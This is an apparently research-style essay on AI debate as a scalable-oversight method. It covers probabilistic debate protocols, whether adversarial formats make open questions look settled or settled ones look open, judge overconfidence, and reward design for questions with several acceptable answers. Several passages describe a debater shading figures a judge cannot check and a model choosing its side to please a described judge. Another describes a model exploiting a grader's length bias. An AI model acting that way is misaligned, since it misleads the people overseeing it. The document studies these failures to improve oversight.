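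Their example is a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher writes a plan: search the literature, leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measure final exam results after at least six weeks, and analyse what remains. Whether a study has a clear flaw is a matter of judgement. Alice excludes a study while carrying out the plan. The protocol requires her to estimate how likely a person is to say that the study has a clear flaw, and she says 3/4. If Bob challenges her, annotators look at the study. Alice wins if close to three-quarters of them say it has a clear flaw, and Bob wins otherwise.

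The full protocol goes through the plan one step at a time:

1. Alice states the probability that the result of the next step is "yes". For a step that calls for judgement, this is the share of people who would say yes.
2. Alice and Bob produce a random number between 0 and 1. Each questions a separate copy of the other, as in cross-examination, to get one number. They add the two and keep the fractional part, so neither debater can control the result.
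3. If the random number is no greater than Alice's probability, the plan continues as though the answer were "yes". Otherwise it continues as though the answer were "no".
4. Bob can stop the debate at any step and challenge Alice's probability. The judge then collects many independent answers to that one question. Alice loses if her figure is too far from the observed share, and wins otherwise.
5. If Bob never stops the debate, the result of the last step decides it.

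This protocol excludes the caffeine study in three runs out of four, whereas majority voting would exclude it every time. The protocol's final result therefore still reflects a divided judgement at one step. Alice also has no reason to claim that the study is definitely flawed, because Bob would challenge a claim of 100% and win.

Small errors are a danger in a long plan. Alice might overstate every share by too little for Bob to prove, and the errors could add up. The theorem therefore applies only to plans that are not too sensitive. A plan M is K-Lipschitz if, whenever the probability of a "yes" changes by at most some small amount for every question, the probability that the whole plan returns "yes" changes by less than K times that amount:

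|P[M with O says yes] − P[M with O′ says yes]| < K × max_z |P[O(z) = yes] − P[O′(z) = yes]|

O and O′ stand for two slightly different populations of annotators, and z ranges over the questions they might face. The condition has to hold for every input to the plan. For a plan that accepts only if ten separate judgements are all "yes", K is about 10. If the probability of "yes" drops from 100% to 99% for each judgement, the probability of acceptance falls by almost ten percentage points.

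Under the theorem, both debaters have a reason to be honest when the plan meets the condition. If the plan would return "yes" with a probability above 2/3, an honest Alice wins at least 3/5 of the time, whatever Bob does. If the probability is below 1/3, she wins at most 2/5 of the time against an honest Bob. Repeating the debate makes the verdict more reliable, and the majority of 101 independent debates would be right about 98% of the time. The number of human answers the judge needs grows with K² but not with the length of the plan, so a thousand-page contract could need no more answers than a one-page contract if K is the same.

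### What the theorem leaves out

People can be divided to any degree on the individual steps, but the theorem guarantees nothing when the plan's probability of returning "yes" is between 1/3 and 2/3. For example, the theorem doesn't apply if the whole question is whether viruses are alive and people split evenly.

A trainer could get around this by changing the question. "Would between 40% and 60% of annotators call viruses alive?" has a definite answer, and a suitable plan would be to ask 100 people and check whether the count falls in that range. But if the true share is near the edge of the range, say close to 40%, a one-point change in the share changes the chance of a "yes" by about eight points. K is then about 8, and the judge needs about 64 times as many answers as for K = 1.

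Even at K = 1, the judge collects about 19.9 million answers to the disputed question (192d² ln 100, where d = 150K) to check Alice's figure to within 1/600, or 0.17 percentage points. The proof uses these constants, and a practical version could use smaller ones. Still, an ordinary poll with a margin of error of 1/600 would need about 350,000 people when opinion is evenly split.

A realistic poll is more like that of Nie and colleagues, which had 100 annotators per item and a margin of error of about ten points. Suppose Alice loses if the poll result differs from her figure by ten points or more. If she says 75%, she survives a challenge about 97% of the time when she is right, but only about 2% of the time when the true share is 55%. A poll of this size can therefore catch a debater who seriously misstates what people think about one step. It could not support the theorem's guarantee for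 a long plan, because Alice could be off by several points at every step with little risk of losing.

The final probability is also not the share of people who would accept the conclusion, because the protocol draws each judgement independently, as though a different person answered every question. In the contract case with three judges, independent draws lead to a finding of liability 2/3 × 2/3 = 44% of the time, although only one of the three judges would find the defendant liable. The ten-step argument gets a probability of 35%, although nobody accepts it as a whole.

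Brown-Cohen and colleagues note two further limits. They assume that debaters can predict human judgement very accurately, which may overestimate AI systems. They also leave open what happens when people answer some questions wrongly. In their model the annotators' answers are the standard, so Alice cannot win by showing that three-quarters of the annotators are mistaken about the flaw.

### Uncertain steps in long arguments

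The 2023 protocol requires Alice to write out every step of her argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) presents a later protocol that avoids this and uses probabilities for a different purpose. It deals with long arguments in which neither debater can find the error. Suppose Alice falsely claims that a huge number has no factors. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each contains none. Bob can use a quick test to learn that the number has a factor, but not which range it is in. If he has to pick the false subclaim, he will usually pick wrongly.

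In prover-estimator debate, introduced in 2025, Bob gives probabilities for Alice's subclaims instead of having to pick one. Here he gives each a 90% probability and adds that exactly one is false. Alice must then choose a subclaim and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. If she doesn't know where the factor is either, she can't reliably gain by challenging his estimates. The process repeats on the chosen subclaim until it reaches something a person can judge.

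Bob's 90% is the probability he assigns to a subclaim that is either true or false, while Alice's 3/4 in the caffeine debate is a share of annotators. A judge who confused the two protocols might poll people about a range of possible factors, which would be pointless.

An honest Alice can rely on winning only if her argument is stable. In a ρ-stable argument, if each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong. The July 2026 version of the theorem corrects an error in how an earlier version defined stability. If the only available arguments are unstable, the protocol rejects them, even when the conclusion is true. This errs on the side of safety, but a rejection means only that Alice lacked a stable argument, and a judge should not report it as showing that the answer is "no" or that the question is open.

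Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, use a similar idea to remove the need for a second debater. They object that debate requires two equally able systems, at least one of them truthful. Their alternative applies to robust computations, whose results stay the same if a small fraction of the human answers change. A single system reports the human answers it used, and the judge checks a random sample. If more than 1% of the reported answers are false, checking 300 of them will expose at least one about 95% of the time. The complete protocol must also verify that the system asked the right questions.

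They consider robustness a natural requirement, because a result is not worth much if changing a few human answers could overturn it. To make a task more robust, they suggest rephrasing a question or taking the majority of several people's answers. A majority vote corrects scattered mistakes but not shared ones. It also does not help when people are almost evenly divided. In a poll of 1,000 people, one person's change of mind would remove a 501 to 499 majority. The random sample shows that the system reported people's answers faithfully, but not that those answers are right.

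### Popularity is not truth

On factual questions, all of these methods have the problem that a debater who predicts annotators well will repeat their errors. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 people answered 50 questions about how an AI model's written reasoning related to the process that produced it. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, far more agreement than chance would produce. The shared answer was right on only 40% of those 25 questions, so a debater who predicted it perfectly would have been wrong on the other 60%.

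Replacing people with AI models does not solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared the majority vote of 15 models with the models' individual answers. The majority was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but models that answered incorrectly tended to choose the same wrong option, so the vote often went against those that were right.

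Copies of one model can share an error too. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) examined nine wrong answers from a DeepSeek model and eight from Claude Sonnet. When each model answered the same questions three more times, all three new answers supported the mistake in four of DeepSeek's cases and two of Sonnet's. Rewording the request also moved the stated confidence of between 4.0% and 9.1% of answers across an 80% threshold.

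Prelec and two colleagues suggested in 2017 that the right answer may be the one that is more popular than people predict, even if it is not the most popular. Suppose 60% of people think 91 is prime and expect only 10% to disagree with them. The other 40% know it is 7 × 13, but predict that only 30% will avoid the tempting mistake. The average prediction for "not prime" is 18%, well below the actual 40%, so the method correctly picks "not prime" even though the majority disagrees.

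The method can also pick out a false belief. Suppose 10% of people believe a false rumour and correctly predict that 10% do, while everyone else has barely heard of it and predicts 2%. The average prediction is 2.8%, which is below the actual 10%, so the rumour is surprisingly popular. On a borderline question, being surprisingly popular does not make an answer correct.

Another proposal tries to protect a debate from mistakes that many people share. Bob may replace people's answers with his own on questions where he thinks they are wrong, up to a fraction ε of all questions. Alice wins only if her argument still holds after the replacements, so a sound verdict cannot depend on people being right about a few particular questions.

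The computer scientist Wei Dai asked how anyone could find out what ε should be. To measure how often people are wrong, researchers need correct answers to compare with theirs, and many important questions have no source of such answers. It is also unclear which questions the fraction refers to. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but debaters who train to win could learn to steer towards that 1%.

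One reply to Dai is to estimate a single annotator's error rate by comparing their answers with those of expert teams who have plenty of time. This is reasonable where extra effort improves answers, but it will miss any mistake that the experts share. The other reply is to raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful tasks, and then lower it slightly. This shows how much human error the system can allow for while remaining useful, but the actual error rate could be higher.

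More data cannot supply an error rate for an indeterminate question, because an error rate counts departures from the correct answer and no answer is correct. The share of annotators who give each answer is still measurable. If a system reports that about half of biologists would call viruses alive, anyone who doubts it can ask more biologists. The report is accurate or inaccurate as a claim about biologists, provided the system does not present it as a 50% chance that viruses are alive.

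## Whether adversarial formats make open questions look settled

A debate usually ends with a verdict for one side, and someone who sees only the verdict may take it for the answer. If so, debate could regularly make open questions look settled. By contrast, a poll that finds biologists evenly split over whether viruses are alive shows that split to anyone who reads it.

### The argument

The worry rests on five claims:

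1. A debate has to end with a winner.
2. Training rewards debaters for persuading the judge.
3. On an indeterminate question, a capable debater can persuade the judge of more than one answer.
4. The winner on such a question therefore depends on something other than the truth, such as how the debaters frame the question, who speaks last or who argues better.
5. People take the verdict as a finding about the question.

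Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a photograph that the judge cannot see. Alice says the animal in it is a cat and Bob says it is a dog. They argue about smaller and smaller parts of the picture until they disagree about one pixel, which the judge can check. Suppose the animal is genetically a cat but looks and behaves like a dog, and the photograph has the caption "The owner identifies it as a dog".

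Alice can start by saying that genes decide what an animal is. She then argues that the caption is evidence that the animal is a cat, because nobody would write that the owner *identifies* it as a dog if it were one. Bob claims that the word in the caption is "cat". Alice names a pixel that is black if the word contains an "o" and white if it contains an "a". The judge checks the pixel, and Alice wins.

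But Bob could also start the debate by saying that a dog is an animal with a certain role in people's lives. Then the caption is evidence for "dog", Alice is the one who misreports it, and Bob wins on the same pixel. Either verdict looks well supported because the judge has verified a fact. But the judge verifies the same fact in both debates, and the result depends on which definition the judge accepted at the start.

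The example does rely on the loser debating badly. A better debater would attack the opponent's definition instead of lying about a caption. The judge would then have to choose between two definitions, and nothing in the image could show which one is right.

The holiday question raises the same difficulty, though it involves no dispute over words. It has more than one right answer, because the traveller could sincerely endorse either destination after hearing a good case for it.

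### Whether a debate needs a winner

In the design that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, both debaters may give the same answer. If both say that viruses are a borderline case, one still gets the reward, but the system's answer is "a borderline case" whoever wins.

Kovařík and Carey also let debaters choose their answers freely, and their model shows when the two should agree. In one version, the answer is a probability, and a debater scores better the closer its answer is to the judge's final belief. Each argument is an independent piece of evidence that shifts the judge by a fixed amount. The shifts add up when belief is measured in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where 0 means 50%:

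final log-odds = starting log-odds + evidence from Alice − evidence from Bob

Speaking order makes no difference here, and each debater does best by using its strongest arguments. From the start, both should give the probability that the judge will end up with. If the two sides' arguments are equally strong, that probability is 50%, so debate does not by itself make a balanced question look settled.

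A limit on the length of a debate can make an open question look settled. Suppose the judge starts at 50%, Alice has two arguments that each shift the judge's natural log-odds by 2 in her favor, and Bob has eight that each shift them by 0.5 in his. A judge who heard all ten would end at 50%, because the two sides cancel out. If each debater can make only two arguments, the total is 4 − 1 = 3 in Alice's favor, which corresponds to a 95% probability that she is right. The judge ends up almost certain about an evenly balanced question, even though neither debater has said anything false.

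Most experiments, like the one by Michael and colleagues, assign the debaters opposing answers. Even *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, which used subjective questions, let only one debater choose a side and gave its opponent the other.

The need for a winner therefore comes more from the design of the experiments than from debate itself. Rules that allow a draw, or let a debater win by showing that no single answer is correct, would avoid forcing a choice, though they would also create new incentives.

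### Speaking order

Researchers can test whether speaking order decides a debate by running it in both orders. Kovařík and Carey describe a kind of question on which the judge's opinion swings from one extreme to the other, even though the question has a correct answer. For example, suppose there are five switches and the debaters argue about whether an odd number of them are on. All five are on, so the answer is yes, but the judge thinks each has only a 1% chance of being on. On each turn, a debater truthfully reveals one switch or mentions something irrelevant.

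| Switches revealed | Judge's credence in "yes" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 96% |
| 2 | 3% |
| 3 | 98% |
| 4 | 1% |
| 5 | 100% |

Alice argues for "yes" and Bob for "no", with two turns each. If Alice starts and both reveal a switch every turn, the judge ends at 1% for "yes" and Bob wins. If Bob starts, he can say something irrelevant, but then Alice reveals a switch, Bob reveals another, and Alice reveals a third, so the judge ends at 98% and Alice wins. In both cases the last speaker wins, and the judge is at least 98% sure of the result.

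Kovařík and Carey therefore propose that if reversing the order greatly changes the judge's conclusion, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. In their model, a judge who ends at 30% in one order and 70% in the other can be wrong by at least 20 percentage points, even when the debaters are perfect.

This test can reveal an unreliable debate, but it cannot show that a question is open. The question about the switches has an answer, which a slightly longer debate would have revealed. And a judge who always favours one side of an open question would pass the test, because reversing the order would not change the verdict.

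### Debates on subjective questions

The experiment on subjective questions comes closest to testing whether framing, order or skill decides the result. It began with 300 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. Four models debated each question in pairs, and a less capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates.

In one format, both debaters wrote their arguments at the same time. Every model argued both sides against every other model, and the judge saw the arguments in both orders, so it made 24 judgements per question. On average, 84.5% of the judgements on a question favoured the same side. If the judge had tossed a coin each time, the more popular side would have received about 58% on average.

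The judge mostly preferred the same side no matter who defended it, which is evidence against the claim that skill or order usually decides an open question. The researchers suspect that the judge's prior beliefs were responsible.

The models' skill mattered somewhat. OpenAI's o3 won more than 70% of the time overall. But two models that swap sides tie if the judge prefers the same side both times, and the statistical tests had only 185 comparisons with a clear winner, across six pairs of models and 145 questions.

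The 84.5% may overstate how consistent judges are on open questions. The researchers reworded each question and discarded it if any of the four debating models changed its view, which removed more than half of the original 300. The discarded questions may well have been the most open ones. The original set also included moral scenarios with little ambiguity, where one side is easier to defend.

In a second format, the debaters took turns, and the second speaker won significantly more than half the debates for five of the six pairs. Having the last word may explain this, and so may the way the debaters got their sides. One model chose its side after reading a description of a judge whose views conflicted with its own, and it often chose the side that would please that judge. The actual judge had instructions to be objective. If the model that chose also spoke first, as the design suggests,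 the second speaker often got the side that the models themselves believed, and the actual judge may have believed it too.

The result also depended on how researchers assessed the arguments. Models won debates more often when they defended what they believed. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments from the same model, it tended to rate the ones that went against the model's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. The two assessments used different AI judges, so the difference may come from the judges or the task.

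A judge who gives the same verdict about 20 times out of 24 may seem to have found the answer even if the verdict comes from the judge's prior beliefs. In that case, a judge with different beliefs could favour the other side just as consistently.

In a 2026 study of factual questions, Carro and colleagues found that the same debates moved judges with different starting views further apart. The judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, grouped in panels of three and instructed to start with either a correct or a mistaken view of each topic. Reading the debates raised accuracy from 91.2% to 97.1% among judges with the correct view and lowered it from 10.9% to 3.9% among those with the mistaken one.

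This effect may partly be due to the judges following their instructions, which were to answer from their assigned perspective unless the debate gave them strong reasons to change. The effect also varied between models. When Gemini 2.5 Pro started with the mistaken view and judged alone, debate raised its accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%.

### Confidence on contested questions that have answers

When a contested question has a correct answer, a debate should make the judge more certain of that answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied whether it does so for people with strong prior beliefs. The judges were 34 people who held mainstream scientific views on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of those views. They assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols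 than surgical masks.

Two copies of GPT-4o argued in the debates, and one argued in the consultancies. Over 448 debates, the judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, with a gain of about seven percentage points in both groups of judges. Over 448 consultancies, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. A later version of the study, also called *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, adds human judges for claims about climate change. In that version, debate's advantage over consultancy ranges from 4% to 10% across the two subjects.

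Debate also gave judges more realistic confidence. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false). Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies.

Even so, judges who were right 70.1% of the time and always reported 70% confidence would have scored about 0.21. The actual judges did worse because they were overconfident, especially when they reported more than 80% confidence. In 2026, Carro and colleagues found a similar pattern among human judges. Those who reported at least 85% confidence after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judges, so high confidence was a useful sign of accuracy but was still too high.

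This overconfidence also occurs outside debate. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 106 people an AI model's answers to questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. After about 20 minutes of online research on each question, they became more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones.

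These results make it plausible that judges would also be too certain about open questions, but none of the studies measured that. None tested what people conclude from a verdict when they haven't read the debate either, so the claim that people take verdicts as findings has only indirect support.

Carro and colleagues deliberately avoided subjective questions. They explain that people hold stronger prior beliefs about politically divisive topics, but that such topics often lack an objective answer to measure a judge's accuracy against. A debate on one of these topics might change a judge's mind without improving the judgement, so the change would not show that debate provides a good training signal. Such topics would need different measures, such as bias and fairness, and the researchers plan to study them separately.

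This is a good reason to leave subjective questions out of a study of accuracy. But if adversarial formats make open questions look settled, we should expect some judges to change their minds without judging any better, so such changes are worth measuring too.

### Cooperation instead of debate

If competition between debaters makes open questions look settled, having them cooperate might help. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on difficult exam questions, using 620 cases in which two strong models gave different answers and one was correct. In the debates, each model had to defend its original answer for five turns. In the collaborative version, the models looked for the point their disagreement depended on, and either could adopt the other's answer. A weaker AI judge then read the exchange.

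Judges were right 62.1% of the time after cooperation, 57.0% after reading separate arguments from the two models, and 49.2% after debate. The advantage of cooperation was greatest for the weakest judges, but stronger judges did slightly better with debate. Judges who always trusted the better model of each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time on average, slightly more often than with any of these methods.

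The models eventually agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judges almost always accepted the agreed answer, even though the transcript showed that the models had started out disagreeing. The judges were right only about 62% of the time, so more than a third of the agreed answers must have been wrong.

The questions came from exams with official answers. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a well-defined correct answer is harder to guarantee when disagreements arise naturally. If two models discussed whether viruses are alive, they might agree on "no" just as readily, and to the judge their consensus would look more settled than a narrow win in a debate.

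Pressure to agree had a similar effect on the AI judges that Carro and colleagues tested in 2026. After a debate, panels of three copies of one model discussed their verdicts. Judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time when the panel was free to disagree, and 53.8% of the time when it had to reach a consensus. Requiring a consensus also lowered the panels' accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

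Removing the contest therefore does not remove the risk of making open questions look settled. Competitive and cooperative formats both ask for one answer, and changing that requirement would probably do more for open questions than replacing competition with cooperation.

### False balance

Debate can also make a settled question look open, because it gives both sides equal room, like a news programme that gives a climate scientist and a climate sceptic the same airtime. This risk and the risk of making an open question look settled call for opposite remedies. Encouraging judges to be less certain would help on whether viruses are alive but would do harm on whether vaccines cause autism.

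The clearest evidence of this effect comes from another experiment by Recchia and colleagues. They asked 192 people four questions each, all with two possible answers. Everyone knew that the AI model they could consult was usually right, and it was right on three of the four. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. The others went straight to a conversation with the model.

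People moved towards the model's answer by 1.60 in log-odds if they had not read the two arguments and by 1.07 if they had. From a starting credence of 50%, these shifts would lead to 83% and 74%. Reading both arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong. It did not significantly improve their accuracy overall, and it worsened their Brier score from 0.329 to 0.376, because the model was usually right and they trusted it less.

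On an open question, the same loss of confidence would have been an improvement. People who saw both sides became less certain than people who could consult only the model, so the result also counts against the simplest version of the false-determinacy argument. However, the arguments were short and did not respond to each other, and the published version of *Confirmation Bias* (2026) limits its conclusions to the simple methods it tested.

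Some AI judges did much worse after a full debate. In the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, judged questions with known answers. It answered 72.3% correctly before the debates and 47.5% afterwards, about the same as guessing. It still chose an answer each time, so its verdicts would have looked as definite as before.

People were harder to argue out of a correct answer. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, judges with mainstream views switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. The rate was higher in consultancies because a consultant who argued for the wrong answer had no opponent.

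### Experts hired by opposing sides

Assigning sides can create disagreement where there would otherwise be little. Courts have long faced this problem with expert witnesses. When the prosecution's expert considers an offender dangerous and the defence's expert does not, the lawyers may have chosen experts who were already inclined towards their side, or being hired by one side may have changed the experts' judgement.

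Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, tested this with 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists. They paid all of them to review the same case files, but misled some into believing they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The experts scored each offender on two standard measures of risk, and the prosecution group tended to give higher scores than the defence group. Because the researchers assigned the sides, lawyers' choice of sympathetic experts cannot explain the difference.

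The experts were not necessarily being dishonest. Murrie says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* that most expert witnesses believe they do their job objectively. Later work suggests that the state of the evidence matters, judging by the title of Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*.

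If two of these experts testified in the same court, their disagreement about risk would come partly from the sides they were assigned. For debate, this is better evidence of false balance than of false determinacy, because assigning sides makes a case look more contested than it is. It also makes disagreement between debaters a less reliable sign that a question is open, since debaters assigned opposite sides may sincerely defend different answers only because of the assignment.

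The comparison has limits. The experts scored offenders separately and did not answer each other's reasoning, whereas a debater can expose an opponent's slanted reading. An AI debater may also argue for an assigned side without coming to believe it. Developers could check whether the assignment changes the model's own view by asking for that view, in a fresh conversation, before and after it receives a side.

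### An experiment that could settle the matter

Researchers have not directly tested whether debate makes judges overconfident about open questions. They have tested how debate affects accuracy on contested factual questions and how often one AI judge repeats its verdict on subjective ones. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues described the experiment on subjective questions as the only debate experiment of its kind, but its results do not include the judge's certainty.

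A direct test could use items for which we know how annotators' answers were distributed, such as the sentence pairs that Nie and colleagues showed to 100 annotators each. It should include items on which annotators split almost evenly and items on which they nearly all agreed. Two different models would debate each item four times, so that each model defends each side twice, once speaking first and once speaking last. Judges would report their credence before and after each debate, and each human judge would see only one debate per item.

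The table shows what might happen on an evenly split item, such as whether viruses are alive, if Alice is the better debater. The percentages are the judge's final credence in "alive".

| Argues for "alive" | Speaks last | Last speaker decides | Better debater decides | Judge's prior decides | Judge stays undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Alice | 90% | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Alice | Bob | 10% | 90% | 90% | 50% |
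| Bob | Bob | 90% | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Bob | Alice | 10% | 10% | 90% | 50% |

Suppose annotators split evenly between two answers, and a judge ends every debate 90% confident in whichever answer was defended last or by the better debater. If each answer wins half the debates, the judge's average credence in each is 50%. This matches the annotators' split, even though the judge was confident after every debate. Researchers should therefore compare the split with the judge's credence in each debate as well as the average.

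If a judge's prior belief determines the verdict, swapping the debaters' sides and speaking order won't change it, and only a comparison between judges would reveal the problem. For example, half the judges might end up 90% certain that viruses are alive and the other half 90% certain that they are not. Comparing these credences with the ones they held before the debate would show whether the debate made them certain or they already were.

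A split among annotators does not prove that a question is open, so the researchers could also show the debate to a new group of annotators. If they agree with each other, the arguments may have justified the judge's certainty. If they still split evenly, a judge who is 90% certain is probably overconfident.

Items on which annotators nearly all agree would test for false balance. Suppose 95% of annotators give the same answer, and judges' average credence in it falls from 95% before the debate to 70% afterwards. If the new annotators still overwhelmingly give that answer, the debate has made a settled question look open.

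Four further debates on each item should let the debaters choose their own answers, including "no single answer is correct". If judges become overconfident only when researchers assign opposite sides, then assigning sides is the problem, and developers could avoid it. If debaters still argue for definite answers when they are free to call the question open, the rewards are a more likely cause.

The experiment would be affordable with AI judges. It could use 200 items and hold eight debates on each, four with assigned sides and four without. That makes 1,600 debates, and judging each one ten times would take 16,000 judgements. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 judgements from AI models for their 2026 study. They also recruited 507 people, so a version with human judges would have to use fewer items.

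## Training and acting when more than one answer is acceptable

People still have to act on questions they consider indeterminate. Someone who decides that "right" is too vague to settle which of two jobs to take still has to accept one of them. Trainers have the same problem because they must assign a reward to every reply a model produces in training.

### Four ways to reward an open question

Suppose travellers ask an assistant whether to visit Alaska or Bali without mentioning their tastes. Nearly all annotators consider both destinations reasonable, but 60% prefer Alaska and 40% prefer Bali. The table shows the average reward for four ways of replying under each of four training schemes.

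| Scheme | Always Alaska | Alaska 60% of the time, Bali 40% | Always Bali | Both, with the case for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the question | None | None | None | None |
| Reward any acceptable answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward agreement with a random annotator | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Reward the share of acceptable answers set out | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

If the trainer drops a question with more than one acceptable answer, the model's reply to it depends on what the model learned from other questions. If those all have one correct answer, training has rewarded only definite answers, and the model will probably give one to the dropped question too.

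Equal rewards for all acceptable answers accurately reflect the question, but they leave the model's choice to chance or to something irrelevant. If a grader gives replies about Bali an extra 0.01 because they are shorter, the model earns the most reward by answering "Bali" every time.

Rewarding agreement with a random annotator might seem to teach the model how divided people are. But, as with the emotion labels, always giving the most common answer scores best. If the model answers "Alaska" with probability q, its average reward is:

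0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

This is highest at q = 1.

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the model's earlier behaviour, which preserves some variety. Suppose the model started at 50–50 and β is the strength of a standard penalty of this kind (the KL divergence from the earlier behaviour). The best q then satisfies:

q / (1 − q) = e^(0.2/β)

With β = 0.05, the model answers "Alaska" 98% of the time. With β = 0.5, it does so 60% of the time, but this matches the annotators' split only by coincidence. At the same β, if the annotators had split 90–10, the model would split 83–17.

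When a traveller asks where to go on holiday, rewarding a reply for covering the acceptable answers favours replies such as "Alaska for wilderness, Bali for warmth". The trainer also has to penalise unreasonable answers, or the model could add an industrial estate in winter without losing reward. This scheme suits advice better than action. An agent told to book one holiday by midnight cannot book both, so it should ask the traveller which she prefers. If she doesn't reply, it could make a refundable booking and tell her that the choice was arbitrary.

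### Hidden differences between people

Trainers usually show annotators pairs of responses, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict the choices. The reward model's scores then serve as the rewards, so trainers rarely write a reward for each question. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examined what happens when the choices depend on "hidden context", meaning anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the annotator is, which instructions they had and how carefully they were working.

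The usual reward model gives each response a a single score, û(a), and predicts choices from the difference between scores:

Pr(a preferred to b) = e^(û(a)) / (e^(û(a)) + e^(û(b)))

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the resulting scores rank responses by Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. A response's Borda count is the average probability that an annotator prefers it to another response. This is because the scores fit the data best when each response's predicted number of wins matches its actual number, so a response with more wins gets a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all responses, and a reward model flexible enough to learn any set of scores.

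The Borda count can rank an option first even though most people prefer another. Suppose the annotators compare three holidays:

| Rank | 60% of annotators | 40% of annotators |
|---|---|---|
| First | Alaska | Bali in the dry season |
| Second | Bali in the dry season | Bali in the wet season |
| Third | Bali in the wet season | Alaska |

Alaska wins 60% of its comparisons with each version of Bali, so its Borda count is 60%. Bali in the dry season wins 40% of its comparisons with Alaska and all of its comparisons with Bali in the wet season, so its Borda count is 70%. The reward model therefore ranks Bali in the dry season first, and training will steer the assistant towards it. If the trainer had left out the wet-season option, which nobody ranks first, Alaska would have won.

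Annotators can also gain by misreporting. If those who prefer Alaska pretend to like the wet season more than the dry one, the dry season's count falls to 40%, the wet season's rises to 50%, and Alaska wins with 60%.

Comparisons also omit how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. If 80% of users lose one unit of benefit from seeing this information and the other 20% gain ten, showing it brings an average gain of 1.2 units. But only 20% of comparisons favour showing it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

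No method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are, because very different benefits can produce the same choices. The learned ranking matches the average when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response. That is plausible for careless mistakes, but not for the Pell Grant example, where the two groups differ about one particular kind of information. Asking people how strongly they feel would help, but it would also give more influence to anyone who has, or claims to have, extreme preferences.

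Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of scores for each response instead of a single one. They tested this on a dataset in which some annotators had judged responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without telling the reward model which standard applied. In one version of the method, the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but 53% for the two combined. The drop revealed that the combined data mixed two standards.

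They then scored each response near the bottom of its range, so a response had to do well by both standards. The best version preferred an unsafe response to a safe one on 13.4% of prompts designed to get round safety training, compared with 25.1% for an ordinary reward model. It was slightly less accurate at judging helpfulness (66.2% against 68.2%).

This caution makes sense when one of the standards is safety. For holidays, it would favour a destination that nobody dislikes over Alaska and Bali, which many people love. A wide range of scores also doesn't show whether people have different values or some were careless.

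Later methods give the reward model some of the missing context. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, describes personalised reward models and techniques that adapt to a group's preferences from a few examples. A model given students' family incomes can mention the Pell Grant to those who need it. But personalisation cannot give everyone the immigration policy they want, because a country has only one at a time.

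### Three forms of pluralism

When a question has more than one acceptable answer, developers have to decide how a single model should treat people who disagree. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) distinguishes three forms of pluralism: a model can present all the reasonable answers, adopt whichever perspective a user or developer specifies, or give each answer as often as a given population would.

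They call the first form Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. To find these answers, developers could survey people, group similar replies and set a minimum level of support. They could then check how many of the reasonable answers a model's reply includes and how many unreasonable ones it adds.

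The main danger is false balance. If 40% of people think 91 is prime, the popularity test would admit that answer alongside the correct one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has, though they note that the language models of the time were poor at this. Stating popular support alone would make the wrong answer look reasonable, so the reply should also say that 91 is 7 × 13. For disputed values, which can't be checked this way, a popularity threshold is easier to defend, but any threshold will exclude some well-argued minority views.

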